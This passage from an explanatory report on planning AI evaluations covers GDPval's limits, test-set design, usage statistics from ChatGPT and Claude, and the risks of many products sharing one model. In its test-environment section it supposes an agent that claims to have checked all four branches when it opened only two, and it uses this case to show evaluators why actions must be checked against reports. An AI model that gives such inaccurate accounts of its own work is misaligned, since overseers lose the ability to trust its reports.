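For example, a hypothetical museum job might have three weighted tasks: cataloguing loans on a computer (0.9), writing to insurers (0.6) and packing objects by hand (0.8). The first two are digital, so the job's digital share is 1.5 ÷ 2.3, or 65%, and it qualifies. A job with a 55% share is excluded, including its digital tasks.

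Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Graders from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which.

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. It also gives the model everything it needs in one prompt. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The published tasks also involve only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the team counted in the chosen occupations.

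Selecting use cases by wages also gives no weight to anything people do outside paid work, such as the parent's question about cold remedies. It misses fraud too, because official tables don't list it as an occupation. Wages also don't reflect how much harm a mistake could do. GDPval values a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage. At $60 an hour, a one-minute answer about a child's medicine is worth $1, regardless of the harm a wrong answer could do.

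Models have improved quickly on GDPval. In the original paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026).

The tasks remain useful for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models a command line and a web browser, then rates them from blind comparisons of their work, using the Elo system used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The ratings don't show how the models compare with people.

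Evaluators can also use a tougher human baseline. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared one model, GLM 5.2, with experts who had used AI. The model matched or beat these experts only about half as often as it did unaided experts. An employer whose staff already use AI would learn more from this comparison.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark from GDP shares or the O*NET list. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so their own benchmark covers 11 domains, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it. Choosing domains this way makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it would be a poor way to look for harm, because someone wrongly refused a government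 benefit can't apply to another government instead.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that larger gains on GDPval went with faster growth in business use of its most capable models. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Squaring that figure suggests that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with only 19 data points the link could easily be chance. This evidence is too weak for a planner to rely on GDPval instead of finding out what people use AI for.

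### The test set and the test environment

Once a planner has candidates, the next job is to build a set of test cases and somewhere to run them. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives guidance for both. It adapts a starter kit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for testing applications built on language models. A good test set meets three criteria:

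- **Representative of purpose.** The cases reflect what the system is for. A test of a medical documentation system should use summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients, not multiple-choice questions.
- **Sufficient coverage.** The cases span the relevant topics, kinds of failure and levels of difficulty. Singapore AISI suggests mapping the categories first and then choosing a suitable number of cases from each, with more edge cases for riskier systems.
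- **Realistic interaction.** The cases include vague and explicit requests, harmless and malicious ones, and different kinds of user.

Adding difficult cases to a test set can widen its coverage but makes it less representative of ordinary use. For example, OpenAI built its safety tests for GPT-5.5 around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to find faults, but readers could mistake the scores for everyday failure rates. A planner can avoid this confusion by labelling each case as typical or deliberately hard and reporting the two groups separately.

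Few planners have enough real cases, so Singapore AISI recommends starting with a small, high-quality set and generating variations. Experts should then check the variations, and evaluators should compare them with real user logs. Comparing them with logs is a useful addition to the NIST and Carnegie Mellon method, whose checks all relied on human review, because an expert may approve a plausible request that no customer would phrase that way.

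The test environment should match production, meaning the conditions in which the system will run. Testers should access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and safeguards. If the real system retains information from earlier sessions, the test version should too. Connections to outside services should return what the real services would. The environment also needs to be isolated so that a test can't affect live systems. For the bank, the drafting system should have a realistic customer database and a working "file report" button, but pressing the button must not send the test report to the Treasury.

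For a system that takes actions, testers should record the steps as well as the result. Singapore AISI stresses checking whether an agent's actions match its account of them. If an agent reports that it checked all four branches but opened the records of only two, it has failed, even if the draft is correct.

The bank can copy its own production environment, but a model developer can't copy thousands of environments that other companies haven't built yet. It can instead build a few typical ones and state their settings, so a deployer can see how much its own product differs from these.

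### The pull towards easy scoring

The 18 scenarios for suspicious activity reports include one about meeting filing deadlines and another about following the official template. A short program could do most of the checking for these two, but judging whether a narrative would help an investigator takes an experienced reader. A planner in a hurry may therefore test only deadlines and templates, get excellent scores and conclude that the system is good at suspicious activity reports.

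The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this drift towards machine-scorable tasks a "selection pressure". It can happen without anyone intending it, because there is a good practical reason to drop each awkward case.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an experimental automatic grader for the 220 published tasks and marked 12 as ungradable. Some needed internet access, which the grader lacked. Three software tasks needed programming languages other than Python, and the grader also struggled with sounds other than speech. Relying on the grader alone would remove those kinds of work from the test set for reasons unrelated to their importance. OpenAI disclosed the exclusions and still recommends human experts as graders.

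On the remaining tasks, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This gap is larger than it looks, because the formula gives half credit when only one of the two graders calls a tie, so a grader that chose randomly between "win" and "loss" would score 50%. The automatic grader, which was based on an OpenAI model, also agreed less with humans when grading the work of capable OpenAI models.

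A planner can detect the problem by comparing the candidate list with the final test set. Suppose 16 of the pharmacy chain's 40 candidate use cases (40%) have a single checkable answer. If 15 of the 20 use cases it tests (75%) have one, ease of grading has probably influenced the choice. Other warning signs are a large share of multiple-choice questions and measures that count words or check formatting when the aim was to test for good advice.

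The remedy starts with choosing the use cases before discussing how to grade them. The Network then recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate grading, checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and using manual methods alongside automatic ones. Singapore AISI suggests matching the grader to the question. In the car-wash scenario, a program can check that all nine deposits appear in the draft, a language model can assess whether the account is clear, and a former investigator can read a sample for anything the other two graders missed. Human grading is slow. Each expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average, so a sample of 50 would take one person more than a week.

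The sample must also include cases that the automatic grader handles badly. GDPval's 66% agreement figure leaves out the 12 tasks that its automatic grader could not grade, so even perfect agreement would not cover them. Where no automatic grader works, the planner can pay for human grading or list the use case as untested.

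## Measuring which uses are most common

Once a planner has a list of candidate use cases, they need to find out how common each one is. The *exposure* of a use case is the number of people or actions it involves in a given period. The pharmacy chain can estimate exposure by counting last year's phone calls, but the developer of a popular chatbot has to count millions of private conversations, preferably without anyone reading them.

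### Sorting conversations automatically

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a language model to assign each conversation in a sample to a category from a fixed list. They then publish aggregate figures, such as the share of requests about writing. In the documentation for its Signals data, OpenAI says that it removed personal information from the messages before classification and that its researchers did not view the raw text.

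Anthropic's list is O*NET, the US occupational database that OpenAI also used to build GDPval. It contains 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*). It also has 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", such as writing computer code. OpenAI's main list is much shorter, and its classifier picks one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) adds a breakdown of work requests into 165 O*NET activities.

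A planner wouldn't learn much from either list about the parent with the two cold remedies. Among OpenAI's seven topics, the parent's question would probably count as "practical guidance", along with tutoring and workout plans. In O*NET it might count as a pharmacist's task, although the parent isn't a pharmacist or at work, because O*NET labels a task by the job that usually includes it, regardless of who is asking.

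A label can also describe either the user's goal or the AI's action. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, classifies the two separately. In the study's example, a user asks how to print a document. The user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. A planner needs both labels, because an evaluator who grades only the AI's explanation won't learn whether the user managed to print the document.

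Classification is cheap and fairly accurate, but a limited search can miss many activities. Wan and colleagues spent under $800 searching 4.5 million public conversations for examples of O*NET activities. When they checked 50 of the matches by hand, 91% were correct. To save money, they searched only for the most promising activities, and they found at least 50 usable requests each for 143 activities. They estimate that a full search would have found that many for 806 activities.

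Published figures also leave out the rarest uses. Anthropic's January 2026 data cover only tasks with at least 15 conversations or 5 separate accounts. Wan and colleagues calculate that these make up 17.2% of all O*NET tasks. When a task is missing, the data don't show whether few people bring it to Claude or nobody does.

### How concentrated use of Claude is

Anthropic publishes its counts in a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (2026), identified more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations from November 2025. The March edition, *Learning curves* (2026), covers 5 to 12 February. Both give the ten most common tasks' combined share of use, with separate figures for Claude.ai, the consumer chat product, and the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own products and workflows.

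| Data from | Top ten tasks on Claude.ai | Top ten tasks in the API |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

These are still the latest figures. In June 2026 Anthropic switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling and began classifying what each conversation produced, but it did not publish a new top-ten share. In mid-November the Anthropic index's home page listed its last update as 26 June.

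The February figures give one reason to keep the list of tests short. The ten most common tasks, out of roughly 3,000, account for almost a fifth of Claude.ai conversations, so a developer that tests those ten covers far more real use than one that tests ten chosen at random.

But 81% of conversations fall outside the top ten. If about 3,000 other tasks share them equally, each has 0.027% of the total, or 270 conversations in a million. The average top-ten task has 19,000. Each further test therefore reaches far fewer people, yet together the remaining tasks matter more than the top ten. Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong answer in 1% of top-ten conversations and 3% of the others. The overall rate is:

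0.19 × 1% + 0.81 × 3% = 2.62%

If the developer eliminated every wrong answer in the top ten, the overall error rate would fall only to 2.43%, and over 90% of the wrong answers would remain.

Even the 19% is an overestimate, because a single O*NET task can include many use cases. Fixing a program's errors is one task whether the program runs a florist's website or a hospital's drug orders. Testing a model on the florist's website provides little evidence of how well it would fix errors in the hospital's program.

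The top-ten share also depends on how finely the list divides use. OpenAI's list has only seven topics, so a top ten would cover 100% of use. Top-ten shares from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and a high share is not evidence that a few tests are enough.

### What people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures come from 1 million consumer messages a month, from July 2024 to September 2026. The classifier follows the same written instructions that OpenAI and economists from Harvard and Duke used in a September 2025 study of ChatGPT. Rijo went through all 24 data files and found large changes in two years:

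| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related requests, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

On Claude.ai, by contrast, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations in February. The two companies attract different users, but they also measure use differently. OpenAI leaves out business accounts, people under 18, deleted accounts and anyone who refused to let the company train on their data. It also leaves out its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* warns that the results probably underrepresent business and technical use.

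OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, which could help explain the fall in programming requests. A planner who saw only the table might cut the programming tests while programmers were giving the model more work through another product. Anthropic saw a similar move from Claude.ai to its API, where use of its coding tool, Claude Code, has grown quickly.

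The ranking is different again for work requests. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) found that 21.6% of work requests to ChatGPT in the United States concerned making decisions, while the share concerning working with computers had fallen to 6.7%. Advice is hard to grade, and its share of requests rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

### Use across several providers

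A company's own data cover only its own customers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, gives a wider view. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Roleplay, which has no obvious place in O*NET, is one of the major categories, alongside programming and technology. Games make up 58% of roleplay.

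Researchers can also use public collections of conversations. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched about 789,000 conversations from WildChat to O*NET. WildChat gathered them through free chat services that ran OpenAI models. The paper found less educational use than Anthropic did and more use for protective services, the group of jobs that includes police officers and firefighters. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with Anthropic's estimate of 4%.

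It isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth for AI as a whole. Public collections skew towards casual use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out. People who know that strangers may study their conversations probably also hold back their employer's documents. The developers' own data don't have that problem, but outsiders are mostly limited to the questions the developers chose to ask. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude use, though its staff still collected the data.

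### How the unit changes the ranking

OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, and this choice affects which uses look most common. In Anthropic's June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Counting messages therefore gives a typical blog post written by chat thirteen times the weight of one written in Claude Code, while counting conversations gives them equal weight.

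Counting tokens can give a different ranking from counting conversations. In work conversations on Claude, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Suppose that 18 of every 100 conversations produce an explanation and 6 produce an app. Explanations are then three times as common, but they use only as many tokens as 3.6 median conversations, while the apps use as many as at least 18. Measured in tokens, apps are at least five times as large a use. The OpenRouter study counts tokens, so its ranking gives more weight to long jobs such as programming than to quick questions.

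Ranking uses by wages can reverse the order again. Conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, but pharmacists are an exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Questions about medicines would therefore rank higher by wages than by tokens.

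The share of users who hold a job can also differ from the share of sessions spent on that job's tasks. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing. The survey doesn't represent all users, since women made up only 12% of the respondents whose usage Anthropic could analyse, but a gap this large is a good reason not to infer users' jobs from task labels.

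A task's share of sessions can also differ from its share of working hours. Anthropic studied 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research, and data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them. The company estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

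Planners should choose the unit to count based on the decision the tests will inform. If they are worried that many people will get bad advice, they should count people or conversations. For an agent that can delete files, the number of actions is a better guide, since one session may contain hundreds. Token counts mainly measure computing use, so they suit capacity planning but are a poor measure of how many people a fault would affect.

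The date of the sample also matters. Personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on Claude on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when medical questions, emotional support and investment advice become more common. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from a single Tuesday in February would therefore underestimate how common medical and tax questions are.

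### Why use spreads out

Early users of a new technology tend to share a few specialised interests, which for language models included programming. Later users have more varied needs. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic describes this as a standard adoption curve and notes a rise in questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because more casual users signed up.

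Overall usage can become more spread out across tasks even if no individual's usage changes. Suppose early users devote 40% of their conversations to coding and 5% to recipes, while newcomers do the reverse. If each group contributes half of all conversations, coding and recipes each make up 22.5% of the total, so the share of the most common task has fallen from 40% to 22.5%.

On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks accounted for 20.7% of use among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among newer users, but only 19% of use overall. The overall figure may be lower because the two groups favour different tasks, though differences between the samples could also explain it.

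OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individuals, too, use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time. ChatGPT's users have also become more varied. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of requests from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

Other causes of the drop from 24% to 19% have little to do with new users. Coding moved to the API, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Some of the coursework has presumably come back, so the top-ten share is unlikely to keep falling by five points every three months.

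API use has become more concentrated instead, perhaps because companies tend to automate a few jobs and run them many times. The true concentration may be higher than 33%, because Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller requests, which the classifier can label as different tasks. A short list of tests therefore suits business traffic better than consumer chat, at least for now.

A developer can use this pattern to plan ahead. If most of a new product's users are programmers and students, the next million users will probably ask more household and health questions and be less likely to notice a wrong answer. The developer should test some of those questions before they become common in the usage data.

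### What benchmarks test and what people do

Several researchers have checked whether existing tests match the work people do. The largest comparison, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 AI agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. The team sampled tasks from each benchmark and had GPT-5 match them to O*NET occupations and skills. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

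Programming dominates these benchmarks. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so an agent could in principle do it. The benchmarks also concentrate on skills in getting information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. The team attributes these imbalances to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to describe and check.

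Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compare the benchmarks with employment and wages, not with the use of AI. This matters a good deal for a test planner, as the figures for computing and mathematics show:

| Measure | Share for computing and mathematics |
|---|---|
| Benchmarking effort, as cited by Wan and colleagues | 39.7% |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 35% |
| ChatGPT consumer requests, September 2026 | 4.6% |
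| US employment, according to Anthropic | 4% |

The categories don't match exactly, and Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues put computing's share of employment higher, at 7.6%. Even so, computing's share of the benchmarks looks roughly in line with its share of Claude.ai use, but more than eight times its share of ChatGPT use. The evidence therefore supports claims about particular gaps better than a general claim that benchmarks neglect real use. Management tasks, for instance, made up 5% of Claude.ai conversations in February, more than three times their share of the benchmark examples.

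In a smaller study, *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six things people commonly ask language models for: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information. Miller identified well-matched benchmarks for only four of the six. The list is short enough for a planner to use as a quick check, though "technical help" is broad enough to include both a jammed printer and a failing database.

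Wan and colleagues found enough public conversations for 143 activities, which account for 31.3% of the Claude use that Anthropic could classify. Their search missed the two most frequent activities on Claude, improving software and tutoring students who need extra help, though it found similar ones. They tried to fill the gaps by having a language model play a worker in each occupation and write requests that such a worker might make.

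These invented requests are a useful but imperfect substitute for real ones. The team had both kinds for 20 activities, and ranked ten models on each kind. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The invented requests are also simpler than GDPval's tasks, which make better use of tools and long files. But they cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval cost an estimated $500,000 or more and covers fewer than 5% of occupations.

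Wan and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order from one activity to the next, so a company choosing between models may not need to test dozens of uses. It should include some uses that involve advising or instructing people, because the models differed most on those and least on checking information and keeping records. The consistent ranking is less useful to a developer looking for faults, because one model can rank above another on every activity while both give dangerous advice about paracetamol.

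Current use is also an incomplete guide to later use. Wan and colleagues simulated workers doing their tasks with a chatbot and estimated how much time they would save. Claude use was still low for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings. Apart from physical work and other limits of a chatbot, the main obstacles were privacy rules and software that the chatbot couldn't access. If an employer removes those obstacles, for example by connecting a model to its patient records, a use that is rare in today's data could become common within months.

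## When many products depend on one model

Usage data from ChatGPT or Claude mostly cover use of one company's products, but other companies also sell products that use the same models. The parent with the two cold remedies might ask the pharmacy chain's assistant, an insurer's helpline or a phone's assistant, and all three might pass the question to the same model. A *platform effect* is a consequence of many products relying on one model, such as a single fault appearing in all of them.

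### How one model gets into many products

Most companies rent a model through its API, as the pharmacy chain does, and can add it to a product quickly. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, mention the payments company Klarna, whose customer assistant uses OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's Copilot, which adds AI to office software. Employees who use Copilot get whichever model Microsoft has chosen. A phone maker also chooses the model for everyone who talks to its phones, and probably few of those users look for an alternative.

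*Connectors* link a model to a mailbox, a calendar or a customer database. Once a company has connected its systems to one assistant, its next project is cheaper to build on that assistant. Independent developers also have a reason to build where the users already are, for example by offering their service inside a popular chatbot. In an August 2026 survey, 52 of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's tools for building agents called them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

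### How concentrated the market is

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's report on business use of AI, estimates how companies divide their API spending among developers:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Two dollars of this spending picked at random would both have gone to the same developer about 28% of the time in 2025 and 41% in 2026. These figures are the sums of the developers' squared shares, ignoring the smaller companies.

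Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and other counts differ on who is ahead. Among the 162 enterprises in Marshall's figures that named a main agent platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reported that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in spending data from more than 70,000 US companies. These figures can all be right, because spending on APIs and choice of agent platform are different measures. In both surveys, three developers account for at least two-thirds of the total.

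However, spending is a poor guide to how widely models are used. Menlo puts open models, which anyone can download, at 19% of usage but 4% of spending. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report, reports that open models cost companies about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Spending on open models is also concentrated, with 61% going to one family, Kimi.

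### Shared faults, shared updates and blind spots

Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for one drug. If a model treats them as different drugs when a question contains both names, the pharmacy assistant, insurer's helpline and phone assistant that use it could all miss the same double dose. Each company might receive two or three complaints and attribute them to chance, because nobody has pooled complaints across companies. A parent who compared answers from two apps that use the model would get the same mistake twice.

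An update can change all these products at once. Suppose three equally busy products each give serious wrong answers 2% of the time, and a new version of the model changes the rates to 1%, 1% and 3%. The average falls to about 1.7%, and the developer reports an improvement, but the third product's customers get 50% more serious wrong answers. A developer can look for problems like this by comparing the old and new versions separately for each major kind of product. Many developers also let deployers stay on the old version for a while, which gives them time to test, but eventually retire it.

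The developer often can't see enough to do this well. The requests that reach its API don't show what people do with the answers, as with the police summary. If customers run an open model on their own computers, its developer may see no requests. Developers therefore need to supplement usage records with customer lists and whatever deployers are willing to disclose.

### The argument about monoculture

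*Algorithmic monoculture* means many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock like that disease, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

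An example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is exceptional. Each firm's own interviewers rank that person first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A shared algorithm ranks that person first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so the exceptional applicant gets a job 70% + 15% = 85% of the time. If both use their own interviewers, the firm that chooses first hires the exceptional applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's interviewers, who rank the applicants independently, prefer the exceptional applicant to the other remaining applicant 70% of the time. This is the 60% chance that they rank the exceptional applicant first, plus half of the 20% chance that they rank that applicant second. The total is 60% + 40% × 70%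 = 88%. Yet each firm is more likely to hire the exceptional applicant if it switches to the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both switch and the chance that either hires the exceptional applicant falls from 88% to 85%.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the other side of the decision. They call it *outcome homogenization* when the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. Imagine five employers that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants:

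| How the errors are related | Good applicants rejected by all five |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 |
| All use one model, which fails on the same people | 1 in 10 |
| Every model misreads the same 2% of applicants, and other errors are independent | About 1 in 50 |

An auditor who tested the employers one at a time would find a 10% error rate in every row. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes the rows. It divides the observed rate at which all five employers reject an applicant by the rate expected if their errors were independent, which gives 1 in the top row, 10,000 in the middle row and about 2,000 in the bottom row. The bottom row is the most worrying for a test planner because a small shared weakness would cause nearly all the rejections by all five employers, even though they could be using five different models.

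In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how people adapted it. Retraining only a small final layer made outcomes more alike than retraining the whole model did. The models were small by present standards, but the result suggests that deployers who only write instructions for a rented model may keep most of its faults.

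There is also evidence from real hiring, though not for language models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The algorithms mostly differed between positions, but they all scored applicants on online games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

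### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A varied market protects people less if models from different companies fail on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

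Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

Newer models still share mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave 32 difficult medical cases to seven AI systems, and all seven failed the same 11, usually in the same way. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. The benchmark collects unusual cases, so the one-third rate of shared failure is not an estimate of how often the systems fail together in ordinary practice. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of AI agents wrote code with the same security flaws across different model families, and mixing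 the models did not remove the risk.

But agreement on wrong answers may only mean that some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data of the kind Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. When models really are alike, however, this method treats their shared blind spots as hard questions. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when the researchers fitted the method to them alone, but the correlation appeared once the researchers added models from other companies.

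This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for choosing tests. A parent who gets the same wrong answer from three apps is no better off because the question was hard. But a deployer can switch models if the fault is specific to one, and needs a pharmacist's help if the question is hard for every model.

Copies of one model add very little as a check on each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model making forecasts. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of ten gives:

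10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Carefully chosen models from different families do somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used texts from 38 models to estimate how differently the models produce their answers. Groups of five chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, which is a useful but limited gain.

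Shared errors can also hide a fault from the evaluator. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it passed wrong answers that matched its own and overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. People who check a sample of automatic grades should therefore include some answers that the grader passed.

### Weighing a use by its total reach

A developer should count a use across all the products that depend on its model. In this invented example, the figures are requests per month:

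| Product | Most common use | Questions about combining medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy assistant | Opening hours: 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Care-home app | Shift rotas: 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Insurer's helpline | Claims: 45,000 | 30,000 |

Questions about medicines total 70,000 across all the products, more than any other use in the table. But medicines are not the most common use of any single product, so a developer that tested only each product's top use would leave them out.

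Safeguards reduce that reach. For a fault in the shared model:

wrong answers reaching people = error rate × the sum, over all products, of (requests × share of errors that the safeguards miss)

If the pharmacy's filter catches half of the errors and the other two products have no filter, an error rate of 1% gives 1% × (12,500 + 15,000 + 30,000) = 575 wrong answers a month. The formula assumes that the model errs equally often in all three products. The developer can check this by running the same questions under each product's instructions.

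The total can still understate the harm when failures happen at the same time. A pharmacist can correct a few bad answers a day but not several hundred in one evening. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of competitions in which people submit code, similarly found that severe collective drops in performance were about twice as common in the most homogeneous competitions, although the typical homogeneous competition did no worse than the typical diverse one.

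The same reasoning favours early testing of shared components, including the model, the developer's standard safety filter, and the connectors and tool software it supplies to everyone. If the developer finds a fault before release, it can repair it once. If 1,000 deployers find the fault after release and each spends two days on a workaround, they spend 2,000 working days in total, and others will never notice the fault. A planner can rank components by how many requests pass through them and test the most used first.

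### Faults that arise between components

A product can go wrong even if each component passes its own test. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use *cascade* for the way components affect one another as data moves through them. One component may fetch information, another may change the model's instructions, and others may add the user's history, block some answers or rewrite the output.

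Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee mentions in passing that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service reads all this and predicts a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply to the crisis, and the system files a formal report, treating the remark as a high-priority case.

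It is hard to say which component failed. The database fetched real messages, and the language model replied suitably to the crisis described in its input. The outside service may score well on a standard test that doesn't include a month of late-night messages. Neumann and Singh call this a component cascade. They also describe a stakeholder cascade, in which the employer, the outside service and the model's developer each see and control only their own part. Publishing the model's weights would not solve this, because the software around the model could remain hidden.

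The deployer is usually best placed to test the whole chain. It could run the employee's sentence with and without the added messages to see whether the crisis prediction changes. Testing every on/off combination of five components takes 32 versions of the system, but the components form only 10 pairs, so a team can start with the pairs most likely to affect each other. Neumann and Singh offer an argument and an illustration but don't measure how often cascades cause harm. Their case is strong enough to justify some tests of complete systems, but planners can't use it to decide how many to run.

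### Reasons to worry less

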